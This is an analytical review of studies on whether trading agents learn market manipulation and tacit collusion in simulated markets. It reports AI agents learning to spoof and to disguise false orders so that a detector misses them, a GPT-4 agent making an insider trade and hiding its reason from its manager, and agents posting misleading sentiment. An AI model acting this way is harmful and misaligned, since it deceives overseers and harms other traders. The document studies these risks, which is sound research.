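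Outside training, a fine is even less closely tied to the agent's reward. A regulator may take years to bring a case, and the firm pays the fine. The fine affects the agent only if someone at the firm changes the reward or switches the agent off.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues used a very simple model to calculate how large a penalty has to be to deter manipulation if it applies every time. In the model, a trader moves around a small grid towards a target level of investment growth. A lack of liquidity in one contract blocks the shortest route, and a manipulative trade moves this obstacle out of the way. Every trade that moves the trader across the grid, whether honest or manipulative, gives a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives a reward of 1.

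When honest and manipulative trades cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most positions on the grid. From one position, it shortened the route to the target from four trades to two. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of a manipulative trade to 4.53, honest trading became the only optimal choice in every position. They found that a cost of 4.91 had the same effect for pinging, in which a trader places orders and cancels them almost immediately to detect hidden orders.

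Making manipulation less reliable deterred it less than making it expensive. Spoofing was still optimal in some positions even when an attempt had only a 10% chance of moving the obstacle.

The exact thresholds apply only to this grid, and the model assumes that spoofing can improve liquidity. But they show how much harder deterrence becomes when detection is rare. The penalty that removed spoofing was 3.53 above the ordinary cost of a trade, and the trader paid it on every attempt. If a regulator caught only one attempt in 10,000, a fine with the same expected value would be about 35,300 times the cost of an ordinary trade, and even that would not deter an agent whose reward did not include the fine.

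Fines are also an imperfect proxy for the harm that manipulation does. In Wang and Wellman's fixed-strategy comparisons, spoofing reduced ordinary traders' combined surplus because those who read the order book lost more than the others gained. A profit reward does not include that loss. Subtracting fines from the reward would deter the agent only from manipulation that a supervisor is likely to detect, and the agent would still gain from harmful manipulation that is hard to spot.

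A misspecified trading reward is hard to fix because some of what it leaves out is hard to measure. A designer can fairly easily subtract an estimate of the expected fine for manipulation. But to subtract the losses the agent causes other traders, the designer would have to know what prices would have been without the agent's orders, which is possible in a simulation but not on a live exchange.

### Would competition or noise remove the opportunity?

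An economist might object that if buying slowly and selling quickly made money, everyone would do it until it stopped working. This objection is strong for round trips that depend only on price impact.

Huberman and Stanzl define a quasi-arbitrage as a series of round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, and grows faster than its risk. If one existed, traders would want to trade unlimited amounts and the market could not function. An estimate of nonlinear permanent impact from market data could mean that manipulation is feasible, but it could also mean that researchers mistook temporary impact for permanent impact or overlooked changes in liquidity over time.

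The square-root rule does not settle the matter either, because it describes the impact of a whole order, whereas the 16-share example assumed that each small trade has its own separate impact and that these add up. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (Itkin, 2026) describes a market in which more and more waiting traders trade against an order as it pushes the price away from where it would otherwise have been. Impact is then roughly proportional to the square root of order size over a middle range of sizes, yet no round trip has a positive expected profit as long as the visible depth of the book stays constant. Splitting the order into small pieces doesn't help, because the opposing traders respond to the accumulated movement of the price.

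Itkin has not yet fitted this model to market data, but the model shows that concave impact alone is not enough for manipulation. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, also designed to have concave impact but no profitable round trips.

The bid-ask spread is a further obstacle. Tsaknaki and colleagues' market has no fixed spread. Their two-speed plan earns 0.000315 a unit, so a spread of that size, about a fifth of the price rise that the purchases cause, would eliminate the profit. Bouchaud's argument implies that market makers also have a reason to set the spread wide enough to cover the impact they expect. In *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025), similar trading frictions are enough to prevent any round trip from profiting on execution alone.

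Still, competition does not always remove every opportunity for profitable manipulation. Huberman and Stanzl cite earlier work by Allen and Gale, in which uninformed traders manipulate the price profitably even in equilibrium. The market survives because each trader can trade only a limited amount. Trading across several markets may also offer more opportunities than trading in one. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) examines whether markets that are safe from manipulation individually can become open to it when trades in one asset move the price of another.

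In Huberman and Stanzl's model, other traders' orders are random and average zero. With linear impact, this noise makes the result of a round trip less certain but doesn't change its expected profit. It does make the profit hard to find. At the highest volatility in Tsaknaki and colleagues' tests, it would take about 77,000 runs of the two-speed plan, instead of 1,000, before an average profit of 0.00104 was two standard errors above zero. A simulator can easily supply that many runs, but in a real market, liquidity and other traders' behaviour would probably change long before an agent had collected them.

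The objection is weaker against spoofing. A trader who cancels an order doesn't pay the spread on it, and the order's effect comes from how other traders interpret it. Competition still reduces the profit. In Gu and colleagues' liquid markets, the market maker's sell orders undercut the spoofer's and made traders who read the order book less inclined to raise their bids. A spoofer that updated its orders more slowly also earned less, partly because more of its false bids traded. But the protection from competition depends on the market maker quoting close to the asset's value.

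Traders can have good reason to keep reading the order book even when they know that spoofers are exploiting it. Wang and Wellman let the ordinary traders choose new strategies with the spoofer present, until none could do better by switching. Fewer of them read the book than before, but in most of the markets some still did. The book contained useful information about prices despite the false orders, so ignoring it would have cost those traders more than the spoofer did.

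## Have trained agents discovered manipulation in experiments?

In the spoofing simulations by Wang and Wellman and by Gu and colleagues, the researchers supplied the false bid. In other experiments, a program searching for profit had to find the whole strategy itself, and in simulated markets such programs have found spoofing, a pump-and-dump and benchmark manipulation. But the researchers still designed the market, the permitted actions and the reward, so each design already contained part of what the program discovered.

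### An agent that learned to spoof

The clearest case is Byrd's Q-learning agent, whose reward was trading profit minus small fees. It traded against 1,010 other agents. Of these, 500 placed orders at random around a private valuation, and 500 traded on the gap between the market price and their own valuation. The other ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price movements from the order book, so a false order could directly mislead only them.

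Byrd first tested whether spoofing was profitable in this market by running a hand-written spoofing program over 1,160 simulated days, with various order sizes and an honest version for comparison. The spoofer made money and the fast traders lost money. The other thousand traders gained, which Byrd attributes to the fast traders no longer being able to exploit them.

He then trained an agent that could only buy immediately, sell, or do nothing. It could not leave a bid waiting in the order book or cancel one, so it had no means of spoofing. After ten days of training it earned an average of $405 a day and lost money on only 5% of days. A second agent had the same reward and amount of training, but it could also place a bid just below the market price, cancel it, or replace it when the market moved. The table gives average daily profits in dollars.

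| Agent | Agent's profit | Fast trader nearest the exchange | Each other fast trader | Each valuation trader | Each random trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 405 | 2,123 | −1,776 | −32 | 59 |
| Unrestricted, bids for 750 shares | 23,644 | 63,851 | −118,565 | 466 | 1,493 |
| 1,000 shares | 100,450 | 20,455 | −293,520 | 1,223 | 3,818 |
| 1,250 shares | 119,480 | −73,265 | −499,619 | 1,875 | 7,025 |
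| 1,500 shares | 120,997 | −101,012 | −546,697 | 2,068 | 7,732 |
| 2,000 shares | 96,195 | −143,260 | −614,292 | 2,523 | 8,627 |
| 2,500 shares | 61,764 | −214,718 | −756,587 | 3,413 | 10,510 |

The unrestricted agent earned between 58 and 299 times as much as the restricted one. It also earned more than Byrd's handwritten spoofer at four of the six order sizes. The spoofer made $88,985 a day, compared with $517 for a fixed honest strategy.

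If we multiply these averages by the number of traders in each group, every row adds up to almost zero, so any profit comes from other traders' losses. With bids for 2,500 shares, the ten fast traders lost about $7.0 million a day in total. The agent made less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. Increasing the bid from 1,500 shares to 2,500 roughly halved the agent's profit but raised the fast traders' losses by 40%. A firm that judged its agent's effect on the market by the agent's profit could badly underestimate the damage.

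Byrd's main evidence that this was spoofing comes from a neural network he trained to recognise the handwritten spoofer from sequences of 20 orders and cancellations. The network gives a score between 0 and 1. The unrestricted agent averaged 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a fixed spoofing strategy and almost zero for both the restricted agent and the fixed honest strategy.

In the experiment, spoofing means whatever the detector flags, as Byrd acknowledges. On about 522,000 sequences not used in its training, the detector raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. A similar network did almost as well, with 556 false alarms and 18 misses, even though its input showed only whether each message was an order or a cancellation, and not the price, the quantity or whether the trader was buying or selling.

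The detector may therefore have learned mainly to recognise a pattern of cancelled orders that only the spoofer produces in the simulation. Market makers on a real exchange cancel orders all day for innocent reasons, so the same pattern might be much weaker evidence of spoofing there. The restricted agent couldn't cancel orders at all, so the detector's near-zero reading for it is weak evidence that the detector can tell honest trading from dishonest trading.

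The source of the profits is better evidence. Once the agent could place and cancel bids, the average loss of nine of the ten fast traders rose from $1,776 a day to at least $118,565. These nine were the ones that relied on the order book, so we would expect them to lose money if the agent's bids were misleading.

The agent had to learn when to use each of its six actions, which is a real discovery but a much smaller one than inventing spoofing from nothing. Its table covered those actions and at most 128 situations, defined by seven yes-no conditions. One condition was whether the market had moved since the agent placed an order that was still waiting. One action cancelled the old bid and placed a new one near the current price. Both are parts of the handwritten spoofer's routine. Byrd also chose the size of the bid and its distance from the best price.

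The market also made spoofing unusually easy. The agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the fast traders' messages took at least 21 microseconds, more than 600 times as long. The agent could therefore usually cancel a false bid before anyone sold into the bid. It still occasionally suffered catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when false bids were filled by accident.

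The fast traders in Byrd's market never changed their strategy, even though most of them lost more than $100,000 every day. A real firm would switch off its program within hours. Wang and Wellman's simulations suggest that such reactions would probably reduce the profit from spoofing but not always eliminate it. Byrd's market also had no surveillance or fines, although he later used the detector to steer agents away from spoofing.

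### Trading to move a benchmark

Byrd's agent could profit only from the shares it traded, but a benchmark manipulator profits from contracts tied to a published price. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman point out in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* that the people who generate the data behind benchmarks often have incentives to manipulate those benchmarks.

Suppose a benchmark is the average price of the day's trades, weighted by volume, and 9,000 shares have traded at $100. A trader buys another 1,000 at $101 and can later sell them for only $100, losing $1,000. But the purchase raises the benchmark to $100.10. If the trader owns a contract that pays 50,000 times the benchmark, the contract gains $5,000 in value and the trader is $4,000 ahead. Whoever has to pay out on the contract loses $5,000, perhaps without ever trading the share.

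Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market in which one trader had outside holdings of this kind. This trader used either simple preset strategies or strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table. All the other traders had no stake in the benchmark and followed "zero-intelligence" strategies, like the random traders in Byrd's market.

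As in the example, the manipulator did worse on its trades but gained significantly more from its benchmark holdings. The traders' combined gains within the market fell. The total rose when the manipulator's outside holdings were included, but that total leaves out anyone who held the opposite side of those contracts. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that, under natural assumptions, manipulation harmed both the market and those counterparties.

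This kind of manipulation needs fewer assumptions about other traders than spoofing does. A benchmark based on trades moves when the trades happen, so the manipulation works even if nobody misreads the order book. In that respect, the result is more likely than Byrd's to hold on a real exchange.

But the agent was designed to gain from a higher benchmark, so it already had a motive to raise it and only had to learn how. A real firm could easily create the same incentive by accident. If a bank trained an execution algorithm on a trading desk's total profit, and the desk also held contracts tied to the closing price, the reward would favour pushing that price even if nobody had thought about the connection. *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, by Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, also studies an agent with a position tied to a benchmark, as part of an argument about the law.

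### A pump-and-dump found by trial and error

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) left more of the strategy out of the design than Byrd did. He used a genetic algorithm, which creates many candidate solutions, keeps the best, and combines and randomly alters them to make the next generation. Genetic algorithms differ from reinforcement learning, but both raise a score by trial and error.

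Each candidate was a list of 800 instructions, and each instruction was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The score was the profit from following the list in a simulated market. Any shares left at the end counted at a fixed fundamental value of 10,000, whatever the market price. The program could therefore profit from inflating the price only by selling shares at the inflated price.

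The market contained 900 other traders who took turns ordering one share each. They based their forecasts on the gap between the price and the fundamental value, the recent price trend, and random noise. Each trader gave these three influences random weights, up to 100 for the trend and up to 1 for each of the other two.

Mizuta ran 1,500 generations of 10,000 candidates, or 15 million simulations. In the winning list of trades, the program bought many shares near the start, which raised the price. The other traders expected the trend to continue, so the price kept rising even though the program bought few more shares. The program sold during this rise, at higher prices than it had paid. Mizuta calls this market manipulation, and it fits the trade-based version of a pump-and-dump.

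He then repeated the search, but this time the program's trades did not affect prices. The same is true in a backtest, where a developer tests a strategy on recorded prices. The winning list now mostly bought shares below their fundamental value and did not manipulate the price. Because nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the program's price impact caused the earlier behaviour. It also suggests that an agent that learns only from backtests is unlikely to discover this kind of manipulation.

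The main weakness is that every candidate faced the same traders and the same random numbers. The program could replay one simulated day 15 million times and measure the effect of each change to its list. The winning list is a script for that single day, so nobody can test it on another day. Mizuta also ran the search only once. He accepts both limits and argues that one example is enough to show such a discovery is possible.

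Mizuta's agent did discover manipulation, but the experiment gives little evidence of how likely that discovery is. Its other traders could give trends a much greater weight than value, so they were unusually willing to buy shares just because the price had been rising. Buying early and selling later is an obvious way to make money from such traders. With less trend-following, the agent would have to profit through the price impact of its purchases alone, as in Tsaknaki and colleagues' market.

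Mizuta's program also needed far more experience than Byrd's agent, which learned to spoof in ten simulated days. Byrd's agent had a table with at most 768 entries, while Mizuta's program was one of about 10^381 possible lists of 800 instructions. How quickly an agent finds a manipulative strategy depends heavily on how its designers describe the market and the available actions.

### When spoofing is the best available strategy

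Byrd and Mizuta each studied one program in one market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas work out more generally when spoofing would be the most profitable strategy for a market maker who dislikes holding inventory. Any learning algorithm that reliably finds the best strategy would spoof in those conditions.

At each step the market maker's algorithm observes its inventory and the balance of the order book. The balance is

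ω = (V_bid − V_ask) / (V_bid + V_ask)

where V_bid and V_ask are the quantities waiting at the best bid and the best ask. The book is buy-heavy when ω is above 1/3, sell-heavy when it is below −1/3, and neutral in between. The algorithm can post a small order or a large one on either side, trade immediately with a market order, or do nothing. Limit orders that don't trade disappear before the next step. The reward is

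r = change in wealth − α × inventory²

where α measures how much the market maker dislikes holding inventory, or owing shares it has sold short. None of these actions is spoofing by itself. Cartea and colleagues count a sequence as spoofing when the algorithm posts a large order on one side and then a limit order on the other.

They measured how the balance of the book affected trading on Nasdaq, an American stock exchange, in April 2023. An offer to sell Apple shares at the best ask had a 12.9% chance of trading within one second when the book was neutral and a 19.1% chance when it was buy-heavy. For Intel, the chance rose from 2.2% to 5.6%. A market maker who wants to sell therefore benefits from a buy-heavy book, and a large bid can create one.

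For example, a market maker might hold Apple shares while the order book is neutral. It posts a small bid for one second, which has a 15.0% chance of trading, then a small offer for the next second, which has a 12.9% chance if the book stays neutral. Each trade earns half the spread, so the expected income is about 0.28 half-spreads. If the only change is that the first bid is large enough to make the book buy-heavy, the offer's chance of trading rises to 19.1% and the expected income rises to 0.34 half-spreads, about a fifth more.

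Cartea and colleagues prove that the best strategy includes spoofing for some range of α whenever large orders can tilt the book, offers are more likely to trade than bids when the book is buy-heavy, and the reverse is true when it is sell-heavy. Market makers who tolerate more inventory spoof more often, while a very cautious one sells its holdings at once with a market order.

Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, found that the conditions held for Apple, Amazon and Intel shares at each of three time steps: half a second, one second and five seconds. They also show that the incentive to spoof disappears as the spread approaches zero, because limit orders then get no better price than market orders.

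The proof is more convincing than a single simulation because it doesn't depend on the details of one algorithm. But it does depend on the model, especially Cartea and colleagues' assumption that at most one unit of a large order can trade. In the Apple example, the large bid therefore carries no more inventory risk than the small one. A real trader with a false bid for 1,000 shares could end up owning 1,000 shares.

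They defend the assumption by noting that few sellers arrive when the book is buy-heavy. For Apple, market orders to sell arrived about once every 17 seconds in a buy-heavy book and once every 1.7 seconds in a sell-heavy one. So the risk may be small most of the time. But the occasional catastrophic losses of Byrd's agent suggest that rare accidents can be expensive, and spoofing could be optimal for fewer market makers in a model that includes them.

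The model also assumes that a large order always tilts the book. Cartea and colleagues relax this assumption, and the result still holds as long as the order makes a tilt sufficiently more likely. Orders in the model are removed automatically, so the algorithm never decides to cancel one. In some cases the market maker would prefer the large bid to trade, since it could then resell the share quickly while the book was still buy-heavy. In those cases the behaviour doesn't fit the usual definition of spoofing, which requires an intention to cancel.

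Two market makers can also learn to exploit each other's false orders. In one test with Amazon shares, both began with an inventory of four units and made a decision every half-second. When they had trained beforehand, they averaged 16.2 and 18.3 manipulative sequences over 50 steps. When they learned while trading with each other, the averages fell to 1.2 and 15.2. One algorithm did nearly all the manipulating while the other exploited the tilted order book, so they avoided placing large opposing orders that would cancel each other out. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) also reports that reinforcement-learning algorithms collude and even manipulate prices in simulations.

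### Language-model agents

A language-model agent can learn about manipulation without a reward, because descriptions of market abuse are common in its training text. The question is whether it would use this knowledge when told only to make money.

The best-known early test is a 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues, who had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. The model was under pressure to perform when it received an inside tip about a profitable trade. It made the trade even though it had been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager.

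The study showed that a model could break a known rule and hide the violation without being told to do either. But insider trading exploits secret information and doesn't require misleading the market about supply or demand. The researchers also supplied the tip, so the model only had to decide whether to use it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and how a model responds to pressure depends on its training, so we can't infer from the study how often current models would do the same.

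A test of manipulation would also have to give the model the actions that manipulation requires. On Barton and colleagues' platform, the model had no command for placing a bid and cancelling it later, so it could not have spoofed in the ordinary sense. The absence of spoofing on such a platform would be no evidence of whether the model would spoof elsewhere.

Language models could also give learning agents a new way to manipulate markets. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) built an agent that trades by deep reinforcement learning and can use a language model to post to a social-media feed that other simulated traders read. Byrd believes this was the first study of such an agent.

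In this arrangement, the language model writes the posts and the trading agent decides when to use it. If the trading agent's reward is profit, training will favour posts that move the price in a profitable direction, whether or not they are true. A language model trained to be honest might refuse to write an obvious lie. But selective or badly timed posts could also mislead people, and the language model might not have access to the trading agent's position.

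### From simulated markets to real ones

These experiments are strong evidence that an agent can learn to manipulate a market without being designed to. We can't infer from them how likely a profit-maximising agent is to manipulate a real market, because that depends on the other traders, the agent's training and the size of the opportunity.

The opportunity to mislead other traders exists on real exchanges as well as in simulations. Cartea and colleagues cite a survey of Dutch algorithmic trading firms, whose programs use between 100 and 1,000 inputs and treat the balance of the order book as one of the most important. They also cite research that used data identifying individual traders on the Korea Exchange and found that spoofing earned substantial extra profits. According to Byrd, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, resolved 16 spoofing cases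 in 2020.

The Nasdaq data are weaker evidence about what a false order would do. More buyers arrived when the book was buy-heavy, but most of the waiting bids were presumably genuine, and good news may have prompted both the bids and the purchases. A false bid would create the same imbalance without the news, so it might attract fewer buyers than the averages suggest. Given the Korean research, the effect is unlikely to vanish entirely.

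Training is a bigger obstacle. An agent probably can't learn this kind of manipulation from recorded prices, and in a simulator the designer chooses how the other traders react. An agent that learned to exploit Byrd's fast traders would probably lose money on a real exchange whose traders responded more cautiously, or cancelled their own orders when they suspected spoofing.

An agent that learns from live trading avoids this problem because the market's reactions are real. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) offers some evidence that agents can learn how their own trades affect prices. In its simulated market, returns followed realistic patterns and prices responded to trading. The agents broadly behaved like a fully informed trader, although they fell short of that standard in some simulations. This result doesn't show that the agents would manipulate the market,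 because an honest execution algorithm also needs to learn its price impact to avoid paying too much.

Live trading also gives an agent much less experience than a simulator does. In Byrd's market, switching from honest trading to spoofing raised profits up to 299 times, so even a simple agent could notice the difference within days. The gain from spoofing was far smaller in Wang and Wellman's market, and at high volatility, none of the methods that Tsaknaki and colleagues tried could detect the opportunity through the noise. An agent on a real exchange might therefore overlook a profitable manipulation because its results vary too much from day to day.

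Surveillance should make manipulation less attractive, and none of the unguided agents described here faced any. But agents can also learn to evade it. In work that Byrd cites, Wang and Wellman trained a spoofing program against a detector, and it learned to disguise its false orders as market making. If a firm penalises its agent whenever an alarm goes off, the agent may learn to stop spoofing or to spoof without setting off the alarm.

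## Can separate agents learn to collude without any agreement?

Most of the manipulation described so far involved one agent exploiting other traders. Several agents can also raise their profits together by competing less hard. Economists call this tacit collusion when the agents keep it up without agreement or communication.

In simulated markets, learning agents do collude without any agreement. In some of these markets, an agent that trades too aggressively soon faces aggressive trading in return, so holding back is more profitable. In others, the agents hold back because they have learned badly, and economists disagree about whether that counts as collusion.

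### Measuring collusion

Suppose two traders know that an asset worth $1 on average is worth $2 today, and each unit they buy raises the price by $0.002. If each places the most profitable order given what the other is doing, each buys about 167 units. The price rises to about $1.67 and each trader earns about $55.60. If they acted as a monopolist and split the profit, each would buy 125 units at $1.50 and earn $62.50.

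The second arrangement is fragile because each trader has a reason to cheat. If one buys 188 units while the other stays at 125, the first earns about $70 and the second about $47. If both cheat, they return to competition.

Researchers usually measure collusion by how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the traders capture:

share captured = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

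A share of 0 means full competition and a share of 1 means a perfect cartel. If the two traders earn $60.8 each, the share is 5.2 / 6.9, or about 0.75, and each would buy about 146 units. The measure can make a small difference look large, since a share of 0.75 here means only 9% more profit than under competition.

### Two informed traders who learn to hold back

The example uses the price rule from the baseline market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). In each period of the simulation, a new asset trades and then pays out its value. Two Q-learning agents know that value in advance. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy or sell random amounts unrelated to the asset's value, and a large group of investors who look only at the price. These price-only investors buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell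 when it is above. They could be private investors who follow charts, or pension funds hedging a risk.

A market maker sees only the total of the agents' and noise traders' orders, and sets the price using data from the last 10,000 periods.

The agents never see each other's orders. Each agent's table is indexed by the asset's current and previous values and by the previous price, and that price is the only clue to what the other agent did. With 15 possible order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each market they tested, continuing each one until neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

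The agents captured a large share of the gap between competitive and collusive profits when there was very little noise trading or a great deal of it, and a smaller share in between. In the baseline market, which had little noise trading, the share was about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Profits were similar at the two extremes but had different causes.

### Aggressive trading as a punishment

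In the quiet market, the agents learned to place cautious orders after modest price moves and aggressive orders after unusually large ones. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. An agent that trades too much gains at first, but its orders move the price, which leads both agents to trade aggressively and earn less.

Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. That agent earned more than usual and the other earned less. In the next period both traded aggressively and both earned less than usual.

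They also added unexpected noise orders. Those equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on what the agents did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to aggressive trading of about the same intensity, as we would expect if the agents reacted to a threshold. The agents therefore also "punished" price movements that neither of them had caused.

The most convincing test removed the previous price from the agents' tables. Without that price, the agents could not react to each other even indirectly, and the share they captured fell to zero.

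Dou and colleagues explain informally how Q-learning can produce a threat without reasoning about rivals. Early in training, both agents choose mostly at random, and aggressive orders do better on average whatever the previous price was. As random choices become rarer, both agents trade aggressively nearly all the time, which keeps prices extreme and profits low.

When the price is occasionally modest, an aggressive order leads back to the low-profit situation, so each update lowers that order's entry in the table. The entry for a cautious order has hardly changed since early training, and it eventually becomes the higher of the two. Once both agents switch to cautious orders, prices stay modest and profits rise, which reinforces the switch. Their tables still favour aggressive orders after an extreme price, and that response now acts as the punishment.

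This kind of collusion requires prices that reveal what the agents did. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational traders couldn't sustain it with too much noise trading or too few price-only investors. When there are too few of these investors, the market maker sets the price mainly by working out the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders then have to keep their orders small enough to hide among the noise trades, and the price reveals little about who traded aggressively.

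### Giving up on aggressive orders too early

In the noisy market, the agents still earned more than competitive profits. But when Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade aggressively, the other did not respond, so the high profits did not depend on a threat of retaliation.

This happens because of how the agents learn from bad luck. In the noisy baseline market, random orders typically move the price by about $0.20. In the example above, that changes the profit on the competitive order of 167 units by about $33, and on the cautious order of 125 units by $25. Larger orders are therefore more likely to produce a very bad result.

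After such an unlucky result, the agent lowers its estimate for the aggressive order and stops choosing it, so it rarely gets the new results that would correct the estimate. After a lucky result, the agent keeps choosing the order, and its estimate falls back towards the true value. Over many periods, the agents drop aggressive orders that would have been profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning and describe the resulting profits as collusion through "artificial stupidity".

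Changing how much the agents valued future profits helped distinguish the two mechanisms. Agents that gave more weight to future profits colluded more in the quiet market, where holding back is worthwhile only because of later profits. In the noisy market, the weight made almost no difference.

### Who loses money, and how much

The table gives average profits per period in three markets with many price-only investors. Noise is the standard deviation of the noise traders' total order.

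| Noise | Each agent | All price-only investors | All noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

The market maker roughly broke even each time. As noise increased, the losses shifted to the noise traders. At the highest noise level, the price-only investors made money.

Collusion accounts for a small part of these losses. If 54 is about 10% above the competitive profit, each agent would have earned about 49 without colluding, because it knew the asset's value. In the quiet market, collusion therefore cost the other investors about 10 of the 108 they lost.

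Collusion also makes prices less accurate. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the informed traders' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. If two informed traders each buy 146 units instead of 167, this ratio falls by about 23%, and the price of an asset worth $2 rises to only $1.58 instead of $1.67.

The paper also reports lower liquidity, but defines liquidity by how little of an extra noise order ends up with the market maker. In the baseline markets, price-only investors absorb nearly all of such an order, and one unit of buying raises the price by about $0.002 whether the agents compete or collude. So although liquidity falls on the paper's measure, someone who had to sell quickly would barely notice the difference.

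Adding more agents reduced the share captured in the quiet market once there were four or more, as economists would expect. In the noisy market the share rose, contrary to Dou and colleagues' own theory.

### Agents that plan ahead together

The agents in these experiments learn which orders have been profitable, but they cannot work out where a series of trades might lead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes Dou's follow-up to the study, again with Goldstein and Ji, in which the learning agents also have a planning component that estimates how today's trades will change the situations they face later.

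In the market, a few informed agents trade alongside a group of investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing with limited means. Without those limits, the arbitrageurs would push the price straight back to the asset's value.

When good news raises the value of the asset, the agents buy heavily at the same time and push the price above that value. The trend-followers buy too, and the agents sell to them as the price comes back down. The agents do the reverse after bad news. Goldstein reports that this pattern differs from both competitive trading and the behaviour of agents without the planning component.

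Mizuta's program also made money from trend-followers, but it worked alone. This is harder for several agents, because each earns more by selling before the others. Suppose the asset is worth $100 and the agents have pushed the price to $120. An agent that sells immediately gets close to $120, while the others sell after its sales have lowered the price. The incentive to sell early grows with the size of the bubble.

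A second obstacle, according to Dou, is that punishment is weak when no large bubble has formed. Presumably this is because an agent that fails to do its share of the buying then has little bubble profit to lose. Ordinary collusion is simpler because the agents repeat the same cautious trade every period and can start trading aggressively at any time.

In the simulations, the agents overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using a more complicated set of price triggers. They settled on the destabilising strategy when trend-following was strong, so the result depends on how many trend-following investors a market has and how much they trade. The agents also need enough money to move the price. The experiment is good evidence that planning agents could coordinate a pump-and-dump in a suitable market, but it didn't measure how common such markets are.

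This version of collusion could be much more harmful than the first. Cautious trading makes prices adjust too little to news, while the planning agents make prices overshoot and then reverse.

### Market makers and the spread

Collusion among market makers would affect more people, because anyone who trades at their quoted prices pays the spread. If competing market makers quote a spread of 2 cents and colluding ones quote 3, an investor who buys 1,000 shares and then sells them pays $30 under collusion instead of $20. Dou and colleagues' experiments can't show this effect, because their market maker quotes a single price and does not try to make a profit.

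Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied Q-learning agents that set prices as market makers. Economic theory predicts that rivals will undercut each other until the spread just covers their losses to better-informed customers. Yang (2025), in slides discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, reports that the Q-learning market makers instead charge a mark-up above the competitive price, and that the mark-up shrinks as more market makers compete.

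Cont and Xiong found something similar with deep reinforcement learning. They simulated a dealer market, in which customers trade directly with market makers instead of through an order book. The market makers shared no information and affected each other only through prices, but they could learn to set spreads above the competitive level.

Yang sees the failure to undercut as another sign that Q-learning favours safe choices. A market maker with the lowest price attracts more customers, including those who know that the price is wrong. A few large losses to such customers could lead the agent to avoid low prices permanently, just as bad luck led Dou and colleagues' agents to avoid large orders. If so, poor learning would cause some of the extra spread without any market maker needing to threaten the others.

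### Would this happen outside a simulation?

The most obvious objection is that the agents need an enormous amount of practice. Dou and colleagues' simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one second per period, that is 3.4 to about 8,500 years of trading on a US stock exchange. Their asset also expires at the end of each period, so with options that expire daily, 20 million periods would take 79,000 years.

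These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the agents may have started to collude long before their strategies stopped changing. But Yang also doubts that real market conditions would stay the same long enough, or that a firm would have enough observations to train on.

A firm could avoid the wait by training its agent in a simulator. Dou and colleagues needed at most six hours for each experiment on a cluster with 400 processor cores. But their agents trained together and adapted to each other throughout. Two competing firms would train their agents separately, each against simulated rivals, and when the agents met they might not react to each other as collusion requires. The price-trigger strategy looks especially vulnerable to this, because both agents have to treat the same price movement as a reason to trade aggressively.

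The results also depend on the learning rate and on how fast the agents stop trying random actions. In the quiet market, the share captured ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across the combinations that Dou and colleagues tried. They describe collusion as robust, and the share never fell to zero, but the range is so wide that the baseline figure of 0.75 is a poor guide to how much real agents would collude.

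In the main experiments, both agents used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues respond that the agents still colluded when given different learning rates, and that real firms may use similar systems anyway because they build on the same underlying models. The first reply is only partly convincing, since both agents were still Q-learners with the same information and the same possible orders. The second is plausible, but if it is right, collusion depends on how concentrated the market for trading software becomes.

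Goldstein argues that it is safer to generalise from experiments on algorithms than from experiments on people, because people may behave differently when they know they are in a laboratory, a problem that doesn't arise with algorithms. But the main worry with these experiments, as with the manipulation experiments, is that the simulated market is unrealistic.

Researchers can't yet settle the question with real trading data, because they don't know which traders use which algorithms. There is some evidence from research on German petrol stations, which Dou and colleagues cite as an example of pricing algorithms leading to prices above the competitive level. But petrol stations display their prices, while a trader on an anonymous exchange has to guess what rivals did from a price that many other people also affect.

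### Is failed learning collusion?

Dou and colleagues define collusion by what agents do, regardless of what anyone intended. The agents must earn profits above the competitive level, and any one of them must be able to gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by trading differently. The agents in the noisy market meet both conditions.

Many economists would also want to see a scheme that rewards agents for cooperating and punishes them for deviating, and the noisy market has none. An agent there could trade more aggressively and keep the extra profit without retaliation, and it fails to do so only because its estimates are wrong.

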